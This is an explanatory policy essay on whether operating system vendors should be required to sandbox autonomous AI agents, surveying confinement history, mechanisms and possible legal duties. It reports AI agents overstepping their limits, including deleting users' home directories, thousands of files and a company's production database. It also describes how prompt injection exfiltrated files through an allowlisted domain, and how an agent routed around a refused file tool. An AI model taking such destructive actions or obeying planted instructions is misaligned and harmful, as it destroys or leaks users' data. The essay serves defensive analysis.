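# Should operating system vendors be obliged to provide standard confinement for autonomous software agents?

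## Agents, operating systems and the case for a duty

An autonomous agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, without a person approving each step. By 2026 such agents worked on ordinary laptops, where they edited files, ran code, searched the web and sent messages for whoever had started them. An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS, is the software that controls a device's files, programs, network connections and screen. Operating systems already restrict programs, and they could restrict agents much more tightly than they usually do. Confinement is a restriction on what a program can read, change or contact, enforced by something outside the program so that the program cannot lift it.

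The policy question is whether the law should oblige operating system vendors (Microsoft, Apple, Google and the groups that distribute Linux) to provide standard confinement for agents. A further question is whether that duty should replace the duties of the companies that build models and agents, or add to them.

### From a request to a changed file

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a typed command. The paper's worked example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

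The user types the request into the agent program, which combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and remembered facts such as the user's city. The program sends this long text to the model, which often runs in a data centre and not on the laptop. The model returns text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a weather service and a city. The agent program runs the tool, adds the forecast to the text and sends it all back. The model's next reply names the spreadsheet tool and gives the contents of the cells. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message after the file is created, or when the program reaches a set number of rounds.

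The model produces text, and the disk changes only when the agent program acts on that text. A running program is a process, and every process belongs to a user account, normally that of the person using the computer. To open, change or delete a file, a process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which directly controls the hardware. The kernel checks the file's permissions, the record of which accounts may read, change or run it. If they allow the user's account to do what the process requested, the spreadsheet appears. To send a forecast by email, the same process would have opened a network connection instead, again under the user's account.

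That check does not depend on where the request came from. A click by the user and a line of text from a model both reach the kernel as requests from a process the user owns. Wiesen, who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that, as a result, the agent "can do everything the user can do" unless something restricts it.

Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program has merely because of who started it, whether or not its task needs it. The weather task needs one web service and one file, but the process that performs it can usually also read the user's tax returns and delete the family photographs. The opposing principle, least privilege, is that each program should have only the authority its task needs. Microsoft endorses this principle for agents on Windows, according to SecurityWeek's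 *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*, and adds that an agent should never hold more rights than the user who started it. That limit is a much weaker standard, because an agent with all of its user's rights would meet it while violating least privilege.

Ordinary programs have run with ambient authority for decades. A word processor could delete the photographs too, but it doesn't, because a programmer fixed in advance what it does. With an agent, the model generates the steps as it runs, and Pirch and colleagues note that the same written instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

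The model also works from text of mixed origin. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that standing instructions, the user's request, tool results and file contents all reach a single model, which cannot tell them apart. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, message or file and an agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. If the page with the forecast contained a hidden line telling agents to upload any saved passwords, and the model obeyed, the damage would depend on what the process could reach.

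"Ring 0" in that title is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because an agent running under an ordinary account cannot normally overwrite the system's own files. It can still delete the user's files, however. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an incident in which an agent's deletion command failed thousands of times in the system folders but removed every file the user owned.

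### Who can limit an agent

Five parties have some control over what an agent does on a device.

- The model developer trains the model, and so controls how readily it follows planted text or turns to a destructive command when a safer one fails.
- The agent developer builds the program that connects the model to files, tools and the network, and controls which tools exist, what checks precede a command and which settings a new user starts with.
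- The operating system vendor controls the kernel and the permission system, and through them what any process can reach, whatever the model outputs.
- The employer or other deployer controls which settings its staff may choose and which network addresses its machines may contact.
- The user controls the task, the folder in which the agent works and the answer to each request for approval.

One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and builds Codex, and Microsoft supplies both Windows and agents that run on it.

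Codex also has several layers of control. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes: the agent can only inspect files, it can also change files inside a chosen working folder, or it has no limits ("danger-full-access"). The middle mode is the default for local work. A sandbox is a mechanism that confines a program, and in the two limited modes every command that Codex starts inherits the sandbox's limits. An employer can remove the full-access option. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration that allows only the two confined modes and includes a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. The agent developer wrote these options and the employer or user chooses among them, but enforcement depends on mechanisms in the operating system.

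### The argument in five premises

The case for a duty on vendors runs as follows.

1. Agents hold more authority than their tasks need, and harm results.
2. Confinement by the operating system would prevent a substantial part of that harm.
3. The operating system vendor can supply this confinement more cheaply or more reliably than anyone else.
4. Without a duty, vendors will not supply it, or people will not use it, well enough.
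5. A duty would not cost more than it saves.

The argument needs all five premises, and the conclusion changes depending on which one is false. If vendors have no advantage over agent developers, the duty may belong with the agent developers. If the market will deliver confinement anyway, a voluntary standard is enough. Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that vendors should have a duty, and they don't release model developers or agent developers from theirs. Anyone who wants the vendor's duty to replace the others would also have to show that the others would then serve no useful purpose, which is much harder.

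### A deleted home directory

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Within days the investor Matt Shumer reported that the Sol version had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot, which showed the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files outright instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode.

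Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering at OpenAI, soon published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports. Most often, the user had turned on full access and was running without a sandbox or automatic review of risky commands. The model then tried to define a temporary directory by changing HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and deleted that folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". He described the reports as a group and did not single out Shumer's.

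The gap between the authority the agent needed and the authority it had is unusually easy to measure in this case. The step needed only a scratch folder, but the process could delete everything the user had ever saved. A mistake with one variable was enough to cause the damage, without an attacker or prompt injection.

It is unclear how common these deletions are. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that they happen "extremely rarely", but the statement gives no number of sessions to compare with the handful of reports. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which leaves a user little time to notice and intervene. Premise 1 therefore looks secure as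 a claim that excess authority does real harm, but much less secure as a claim about how much harm it does.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI had already warned in its published documentation that the model tended to take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions urging persistence made this worse. Training had not removed the tendency by release, which is a reason for a limit that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

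But the case also poses a problem for advocates of a duty, because Shumer's Mac already had the means to confine the agent. OpenAI's sandbox for Codex is on by default and uses a framework built into macOS, so it needs no extra installation. It would have blocked the deletion unless the working folder was the personal folder itself, but the user had chosen to run Codex without it. A law that merely required Apple to provide a sandbox would therefore have changed nothing. A rule about how easily users can switch confinement off might have made a difference, as might a minimum protection for personal files that stays in place even in full-access mode.

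OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Sottiaux said the company did not want such deletions even when a user had given up the safeguards, and promised to steer people towards safer modes. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand summary of The Decoder's reporting, lists two changes that OpenAI, the agent's developer, later made: deletion commands now check their target before they run, and a route by which full access could start unintentionally is now closed. Some users may therefore never have meant to give up the sandbox.

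### What the other premises depend on

Whether confinement would prevent a substantial part of the harm depends on which kind of harm dominates. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that run on users' own machines and found that several of the agents' protections failed even against modestly skilled attackers. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. They conclude that established operating system techniques can mitigate many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' capabilities remain insecure by design.

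Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that an agent could still make a file write through the command line after its file tool had refused it. A restriction on the process covers every route, including those that a check inside one tool misses. But they also stress that a sandbox limits authority only at the agent's outer boundary. Inside that boundary, a sentence from a poisoned web page can still influence the model in the same way as the user's own request, and the agent can misuse whatever the sandbox permits.

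Agents can also cause harm beyond the device they run on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Limits on the agent's network access or credentials might have helped, but limits on local files would not have.

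Wiesen's account of working on Codex is the best evidence that operating system vendors are better placed than agent developers to provide confinement. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, people using Codex on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or allow everything. None of the isolation features that Windows then offered suited an agent that might run any developer tool. His team's first attempt could only discourage network use, because a program that ignored certain settings could still connect. The version that worked needed two extra user accounts, firewall rules and administrator rights at setup. Every other agent developer on Windows faced the same job, and Microsoft could have done it once, in the kernel, for all of them.

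OpenAI did manage it, however, and it also knew what its agent needed to reach, which Microsoft could not know. Somebody has to write the confinement policy, which lists the files, network addresses and functions that a confined agent may use. The kernel contains no information about whether a given task requires one spreadsheet or a whole folder of source code. The third premise is most plausible as a claim about enforcement, but doubtful as a claim about who should choose the limits.

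The fourth premise concerns both the supply of confinement and its use. Microsoft has trialled a separate workspace for agents in a preview version of Windows 11, where agents have their own accounts and restricted access to folders, so at least one vendor has begun to build confinement for its own commercial reasons. But the feature is off by default, and the July deletions mostly involved people who had a sandbox available and did not use it. A duty that addressed only supply might take effect when vendors were already solving that part of the problem.

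Much of the burden of a duty would be time lost by users. Wiesen's team found that overly strict limits on writing files would mean constant requests for approval, and avoiding those requests is the main attraction of full access. A badly drafted duty could push more people into full access, the mode in which Shumer lost his files. Vendors would also face engineering costs, which would weigh more on a small Linux distributor than on Apple. A less obvious drawback would arise if a vendor with its own agent gained the power to decide what rival agents may reach.

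## What confinement can and cannot prevent

Premise 2 is that confinement by the operating system would prevent a substantial part of the harm that agents do. Engineers have worked on confining programs since the early 1970s, and they found early on that keeping a program away from files is much easier than keeping it from passing on what it has already read.

### Leaks, monitors and deputies

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Computer scientists already knew well enough how to stop such a program from opening files it had no permission to use. Lampson wanted to stop it from leaking the data it did have permission to use, and he called this the confinement problem. The program could write to a file that its owner would collect later, send a message to another process, or encode information in the bill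 for its services. It could also vary its load on the machine while a partner program measured the slowdown. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning a route not designed to carry information.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close every route for leaking data, but Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical" because the program could not even call the operating system. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must either be trusted by the customer or be confined itself. The operating system would be trusted. If blocking every covert channel took too many resources, the customer could accept a limit on how much data might leak.

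Confining an agent is usually meant to do more than stop leaks. Most sandboxes do more to limit access, a problem Lampson considered largely solved, than to prevent leaks, which he considered hard. He also observed that bad work by a program shows in its output, while a leak generally leaves no evidence there. The deletions of July 2026 became public because people noticed that their files were gone. If the agents had copied the same files to a stranger instead, the owners might never have found out, so public reports probably understate leaks.

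*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor for enforcing access limits. This component checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of permitted uses. Programs must be unable to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel found that commercial systems did not meet these requirements. Honeywell's GCOS III, for example, suspended its memory checks while the operating system worked on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

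Modern kernels contain millions of lines of code, so they fail the size condition by a much wider margin. They do better on the other two conditions than checks inside an agent program, which run with the same privileges as the code they are supposed to restrain. Anderson's panel also doubted that anyone could secure a finished system by adding protection to it, which gives some support to building confinement into the operating system.

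Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main argument for it was only that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Another principle was that access should be off unless somebody grants it. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that users would routinely apply it correctly. The popularity of full-access modes suggests that agent sandboxes are not yet that easy to use.

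Even a program with suitably limited authority can misuse it on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to write there but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

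The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

An agent that reads planted text is in much the same position, because it has the user's authority and receives an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes this as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by making it use the right token for each job, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Capabilities can limit the agent's authority, but an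 attacker may still get it to misuse whatever authority remains.

### From a restricted process to a virtual machine

Four kinds of mechanism are in common use, and they differ in how much of the machine a confined program shares with everything else. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for several of them on Linux. The paper's own sandbox, also called Sandlock, needs no administrator rights to restrict a process. The kernel enforces rules fixed in advance, such as which folders a program may open. A separate supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which web address it tries to reach.

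| Mechanism | What it separates | Start-up time in Wang and Zheng's comparison | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Chosen files, addresses and system functions, for one program and whatever it starts | About 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Somebody has to list every folder the tools need |
| Separate account and session | Files by ownership; with its own session, also the desktop and its running programs | Not measured | Setup usually needs administrator rights, and shared files need explicit permissions |
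| Container | Its own view of the file system, processes and network, on the shared kernel | About 300 ms (Docker) | Users must build and update a file-system image |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | About 100 ms (Firecracker) | Needs hardware support and a way to move files in and out |

The mechanisms are listed roughly from weakest to strongest isolation. The order is least reliable at the top, since a tightly restricted process may reach less than a second account with generous permissions, and developers often combine the two. The larger increase in isolation comes with the virtual machine at the bottom. The first three mechanisms share the computer's main kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program out. A program in a virtual machine would have to defeat both its own kernel and the layer beneath it. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what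 Sandlock protects against, and they recommend a small virtual machine where mutually hostile customers share one computer.

The virtual machine started faster than the container, so speed does not follow the same order. A fraction of a second matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each would add about nine seconds of waiting, compared with less than a fifth of a second for Sandlock. A developer can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but then every command runs under the same limits.

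Once a program is running, confinement can add very little delay. Redis, a widely used database, handled requests as quickly under Sandlock as with no sandbox, and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call that takes at least a tenth of a second. The figures come from one workstation, and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. Still, six milliseconds is so far below any delay a person would notice that speed looks like a poor reason to leave an agent on Linux unconfined. It is less clear how convenient confinement is. Wang and Zheng ran four common build tools successfully after granting them access to their temporary folders, but left a systematic compatibility study for later.

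### A policy for a website

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update an online shop. The site's repository, the folder that holds its code and the history of changes, is on the developer's laptop. The agent also needs to know how the production server is set up. This is the machine that serves the site to the public, and its configuration file, which contains the password to the customer database, is available through a shared folder. The developer writes this policy:

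- **Read and change:** the repository and one temporary folder.
- **Read only:** the production server's configuration.
- **Contact:** the model provider, the code-hosting service and the registry that supplies the site's software packages.
- **Everything else:** no access.

While fixing a slow page, the agent mistakenly tries to edit the production configuration. The kernel blocks the write, so the live site is unaffected. It would also block the July error, since the developer's personal folder is outside the policy. But if the agent deletes the checkout page from the repository, the sandbox allows it. The developer can restore the last saved version but loses any work done since. Sandlock can reduce that loss by holding a program's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them.

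A malicious package gets further. Many packages run a script when installed, and this one's script searches for the developer's login keys and tries to send them to the package's author. The sandbox blocks both steps because its policy doesn't allow access to the keys or the author's server. But the script can read the configuration and alter the repository, as any process in this sandbox can. The package can also do nothing suspicious until the developer publishes the site and it runs on the production server, where the laptop's sandbox has no effect.

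If a documentation page contains hidden instructions to send the configuration to an address already on the list, the sandbox does not block the theft, because the policy permits the agent to read the file and contact the address. Researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack in January 2026, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only listed domains, but one of them belonged to Anthropic. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

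Finer rules would help in some cases. Sandlock can filter web requests by type and path as well as destination, although for encrypted traffic the user has to install a certificate that lets the sandbox read the requests. A rule against uploads would have stopped the attack on Cowork, along with any uploads the agent made for its user. If the user needs uploads, a rule about paths doesn't help, because uploads to the user's account and the attacker's use the same path and differ only in the key.

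Finally, the agent makes a harmful change inside the repository by removing the check that prevents customers from opening one another's orders. It may have followed instructions planted in text it read, or it may have made a mistake. The policy allows changes to that file, and the kernel does not distinguish this edit from the one the developer wanted. Automated tests or a careful reviewer might catch it.

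Moving the agent into a virtual machine with the same shared folders and the same list of addresses would not prevent the leak or the bad edit. Stronger isolation makes a policy harder to break, but an attacker can still do any damage the policy allows.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the pattern behind the leak in the website example. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. The website agent meets all three because it can read the configuration file, takes in packages and documentation, and can connect to three permitted destinations.

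Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. He distrusts filters said to catch 95% of attacks, because a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways and an attacker needs only one that works. An operating system can remove one of the three, for instance by cutting off a process's network access. But when the task needs all three, Wang and Zheng accept that confining one process cannot break the combination, since whatever the sandbox permits for the legitimate task can also be used for the theft.

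One proposal is to split the task into stages with different limits. In the website example, one stage could read the configuration with no network access and write a short list of the software versions the server uses. A later stage could use that list to download suitable packages but could not open the configuration. Each stage runs in its own sandbox, and the only link between them is a pipe, a one-way channel that carries the first stage's output to the second.

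Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including whether it refused an unlisted address and whether one stage could open a folder granted only to another. Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten. The checks show that it can enforce the separation, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. Similarly, Anderson's panel said in 1972 that when a hired team of attackers finds no flaw in a system, the system's security is still unknown.

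The two authors also caution that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage could put the database password in its list of software versions. They add that somebody has to divide the task correctly, because Sandlock enforces whatever division it receives. If a single model reads the output of every stage and chooses each next command, text planted in one stage can influence all the later ones. The agent developer therefore has to extend the separation to what the model reads, because a kernel cannot do this.

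OpenAI took the simpler course of removing one of the three. Its Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which it began rolling out in June 2026, limits outbound requests that could carry stolen data. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approved of the design, partly because its limits don't depend on another AI model's judgement. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode reduced functionality and was not meant for everyone, so the default settings leave most users more exposed to data theft.

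Anthropic has worked on the problem from the model's side. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic review of the agent's actions replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. If that result held for other agents and for attackers who adapted to the defence, operating systems would have much less injection damage to prevent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested that an attack might still succeed if a project's instructions for running its tests included a routine download of a package that steals data.

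Accidents also remain possible. In a separate experiment with plainly dangerous commands, auto mode would have blocked 89%, compared with the 13.6% that human reviewers refused. A sandbox would still stop any of the remaining 11% that needed access its policy did not allow.

### Harm within the rules

The most direct evidence for premise 2 comes from Pirch and colleagues' attacks on four agents. Five of the attacks tested sandboxing by trying to overwrite the agent's core code, extract its standing instructions, read secrets from its environment, steal stored credentials and alter its settings. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Against IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which ran with some form of sandbox, only two of fifteen attempts succeeded. The sandboxes may not explain the whole difference, because the agents also differ in other ways and Pirch and colleagues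 tried direct attacks, not elaborate chains of them. But the difference is large, and the attacks sought the kind of access that a kernel can control.

The same experiments also show the limits of that control. All four agents sent messages to people they were not authorised to contact, including NemoClaw, whose network filter was the only one that stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages. Messaging was part of the agent's job, so the channel had to stay open.

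*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between what users authorise and what operating systems control. A user authorises a task, such as summarising a project's results, while the system grants access to files and networks. An agent with permission to read an internal service, summarise what it finds and write a report can leak secrets through the report, even though each step is legitimate on its own. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, propose an operating system in which an agent declares its task in advance and receives only the functions that the task requires. The proposal is a design, and it leaves open how to build the part in which the agent would run. It also depends on someone writing an accurate declaration, so the old problem of writing the policy remains in a new form.

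Remote services are a bigger gap, as the loss of PocketOS's database showed. If the website agent had a login for the shop's hosting company, it could delete the customer records there through a permitted connection, because the laptop's kernel cannot control the host's machines. An operating system can keep a login out of the agent's reach, but if the task needs the login, only the remote service can limit what the login permits. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

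Policies also tend to permit more than they appear to, so software can follow its list of permitted sites and still send data to outsiders. PromptArmor found in November 2025 that the default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service that records whatever anyone sends to it. The list of trusted domains for Salesforce's agent included one whose registration had lapsed. Security researchers registered the domain and received data about sales prospects.

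A policy can also be right at the start of a task and too permissive later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a second source file only until a set of tests passes. An ordinary sandbox leaves the file available for the whole session. The paper's system, Portico, grants access when the need arises and withdraws it afterwards. Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse a withdrawn permission, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. The comparison shows that withdrawal works, but does not measure how often agents misuse leftover access. Portico also needs a written contract for each task, stating what the agent may request and when the permission ends.

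Few users could write such a contract. Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings wherever they could, because stricter ones require expert knowledge that ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to have. Small errors were enough to expose IronClaw's settings and NemoClaw's standing instructions. Capable models can sometimes escape a weakly configured sandbox by themselves.

These limits support the objection that standard confinement could create false confidence. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that seem impossible to defeat, could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole". A person who reads that an agent is "sandboxed" may stop checking its code changes, or give it a login they would otherwise have withheld. An employer may relax the same precautions for a thousand staff. If the sandbox blocks deletions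 but allows leaks, people could respond to the real reduction in the risk of deletion by taking more risk of leaks.

It is plausible that people would supervise a confined agent less carefully, but the experiments do not test this conjecture. Wang and Zheng measured speed and enforcement, and Pirch and colleagues measured attacks. It is also a weaker objection to confinement because many people already supervise unconfined agents very little. In Anthropic's experiment, more than 86% of the human reviewers let a plainly dangerous command through.

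### A smaller loss

Supporters of confinement can concede most of these failures and still argue that a limited loss is better than an unlimited one. Lampson took this view of covert channels when he suggested limiting their capacity. The NCSC takes the same view of prompt injection, advising developers to reduce the risk and impact of attacks rather than hope for a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The agency adds that language models may be unsuitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

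Under the website policy, only one repository, a temporary folder and one configuration file are at risk, instead of every file in the developer's account. The developer can keep a second copy of the repository and knows which password to change if something goes wrong.

False confidence would have to make people much more careless to cancel out the benefit of confinement. Expected loss is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss in each. If confinement cut the average loss to a tenth, people would be worse off only if their carelessness led to more than ten times as many incidents. The tenfold figure is an illustration, but something of that order seems reasonable for accidental deletion, since the damage depends largely on how many files the agent can change.

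The reply is weaker for leaks, because the number of files exposed is a poor guide to the harm. The configuration file is tiny, but an attacker who could reach the database could use its password to open every customer's records. A sandbox that hides ten thousand photographs but exposes that password may not have prevented most of the harm. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for accidental destruction and for the theft of files unrelated to the task, but much weaker for secrets the task needs, actions on remote services and bad changes to the work itself.

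The developer could reduce the remaining loss considerably by giving the agent a copy of the configuration without the password. Any of the four mechanisms could enforce that policy, and the agent would probably do its job just as well. But someone has to understand the task well enough to know that the agent needs the server's settings and not its password.

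## What a duty could require, and of whom

Under a law requiring operating system vendors to "provide standard confinement", a vendor might only have to publish a sandbox that developers are free to ignore, or it might have to stop unconfined agents from running at all. Three other possible duties fall between these extremes.

### Five duties

| Duty | Vendor | Agent developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
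| Offer a mechanism to any developer | Builds a sandbox that suits agents and opens it to everyone | No longer has to build one | Gains only if the agent uses it |
| Document it and keep it stable | Publishes what it blocks and gives notice of changes | Can rely on it after system updates | Meets fewer sandboxes that fail after an update |
| Defend it as a security boundary | Repairs any flaw that lets a program out | Can pass reports of escapes to the vendor | Receives repairs with ordinary updates |
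| Switch it on by default for agents | Identifies agents and chooses their starting limits | Has to ask for any further access | Starts with protection and has to approve exceptions |
| Refuse to run unconfined agents | Blocks them and closes the ways round the block | Cannot sell a full-access mode | Loses the option of running without limits |

A vendor could provide a confinement mechanism that doesn't suit agents. Windows already had a sandbox called AppContainer when Wiesen began work on Codex, but Microsoft had built it for apps whose needs can be specified in advance, and those of Codex cannot. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, could run any developer tool, but it cut the agent off from the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home did not include it. A useful duty would therefore have to describe the kind of program the sandbox must support and cover every edition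 the vendor sells.

Documentation and stability matter separately, as Apple's systems show. Codex and Claude Code both confine commands with Seatbelt, a macOS sandbox framework. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that gives direct access to Seatbelt, and the software company Tessl describes the command as sparsely documented. The Hacker News commenter mike_hearn wrote that using Seatbelt correctly takes expert knowledge of macOS internals, which change with every release. He had just reported a vulnerability to a well-known company that had used it incorrectly. Apple does maintain a stable set of permissions for common uses, but an agent that runs arbitrary tools may not fit them. Stability can also conflict with security, since closing a hole in a sandbox can break programs that depended on the old behaviour.

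A security boundary is a barrier whose failures the vendor commits to treating as vulnerabilities and fixing. Microsoft's published list for Windows includes AppContainer and the barriers between user accounts, login sessions and virtual machines, but excludes Controlled Folder Access, which protects chosen folders from apps that may be malicious. Microsoft intends to fix sufficiently serious flaws in a listed boundary "where commercially reasonable", but may not fix a way around Controlled Folder Access until a later version of Windows. A legal duty would replace this discretion with an obligation to make fixes, presumably by a deadline.

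Such a duty would cover an agent breaking out of its policy but not the theft of a configuration file through an address the policy allows, because in that case no barrier has failed. This distinction is already unclear for coding agents. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, examined Claude Code, Codex and Cursor and found it hard to tell which attacks their developers regarded as working "by design" and which they would fix.

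At present the agent's developer usually decides whether it runs in a sandbox by default. In May 2026, according to Plaskett, the command-line version of Claude Code ran without a sandbox unless the user chose one, while Cursor's desktop program on macOS started with one. The code editor Zed turned on a sandbox for all users in version 1.14. A default in the operating system could remove these differences between agents, but the vendor would have to choose limits for tasks it knows nothing about. Choosing limits is easier where agents pass through a channel the vendor built. Microsoft (2025) announced a default security policy for agent connectors, the programs through which agents on Windows can reach files and applications.

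Requiring operating systems to refuse to run unconfined agents would be a much larger step. All the agents Plaskett reviewed offer some way to run a tool outside the sandbox, typically with the user's permission. Some unrestricted use is sensible. For example, Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, intended only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which already limit the damage an agent can do. A rule against unconfined agents would have to count those containers and virtual machines as confinement.

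It would also have to bind the owner of the computer. Under Microsoft's criteria, administrators control a device's security and can disable its protections, and the user of a home computer is generally an administrator. A vendor could not reliably refuse to run a program without taking away some of that control.

Of the five duties, only the default and the refusal require the operating system to recognise an agent. Under the other three, the developer chooses whether to use the sandbox, and the vendor can document and repair it without knowing what runs inside.

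### Three meanings of "standard"

A duty to provide standard confinement could require a standard interface, a standard strength or a standard default. Windows, macOS and Linux have a standard interface if a developer can write a policy that lets an agent change one folder and contact one address, and the policy works unaltered on all three. Their confinement could still differ in strength. If Windows enforces the policy with a virtual machine and Linux with a restricted process, a flaw in the host kernel might let the agent escape on Linux but not on Windows. And if another company's agent starts with access to the whole disk, there is no standard default.

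Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) resemble this example. MXC is a toolkit that runs an agent, or the code an agent generates, under a policy the developer supplies. Microsoft released a preview in mid-2026 and the finished version in October. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that one policy model can map to different kinds of isolation. Coding agents get a restricted process because they need quick responses, while a micro virtual machine, then planned, would suit agents that handle sensitive data. Each developer still decides what the policy allows.

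Even the interface was incomplete in the preview. In August 2026 Microsoft listed features that worked on only some systems. Windows could not yet enforce a list of forbidden folders, and macOS could not route traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that can filter it. A rule allowing access to everything except the folder with a developer's login keys would not have protected that folder on Windows. Microsoft also warned that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any of them as a security boundary. After the October release, CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) still advised developers to check the actual file and network rules on each system they use.

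Operating systems can confine agents with similar strength without sharing a common interface. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine on both macOS and Windows, as Willison (2026) notes, but it uses Apple's virtualisation framework on one and Microsoft's on the other. A regulator could also set a standard default without requiring similar strength or a common interface. It could require every agent to start with one working folder and no network access, and leave each vendor to enforce that in its own way.

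The three kinds of standard help different people. A common interface mostly saves developers work. A common default protects users who never open the settings. A common level of strength would let an employer allow the same agent on every machine without comparing sandboxes, but it is the hardest to specify because somebody has to decide which attacks the sandbox must withstand. Requiring the strength of a virtual machine would rule out the restricted processes that coding agents use for speed. A lower requirement might not suit an agent that runs code from strangers.

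### Four ways to impose a duty

A voluntary standard is a specification that companies may adopt, often one they have written together. A purchasing condition binds vendors that want a particular customer's business, such as a government that buys only systems with a documented sandbox. Product regulation applies to everything sold in a market, and a regulator can penalise a vendor that falls short. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards and lets it decide how to prevent harm.

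A voluntary standard suits a common interface best, because the details change too fast for legislation. In Microsoft's August example, a developer blocked network access with a setting called `allowOutbound`. The October example for version 1.0 used a differently structured setting called `egress`. A law prescribing the August wording would have been out of date within weeks. Repairs, however, need deadlines and someone to enforce them, which a contract or a regulator can supply. Making vendors refuse to run unconfined agents would probably require regulation, because few would voluntarily turn away software their customers want.

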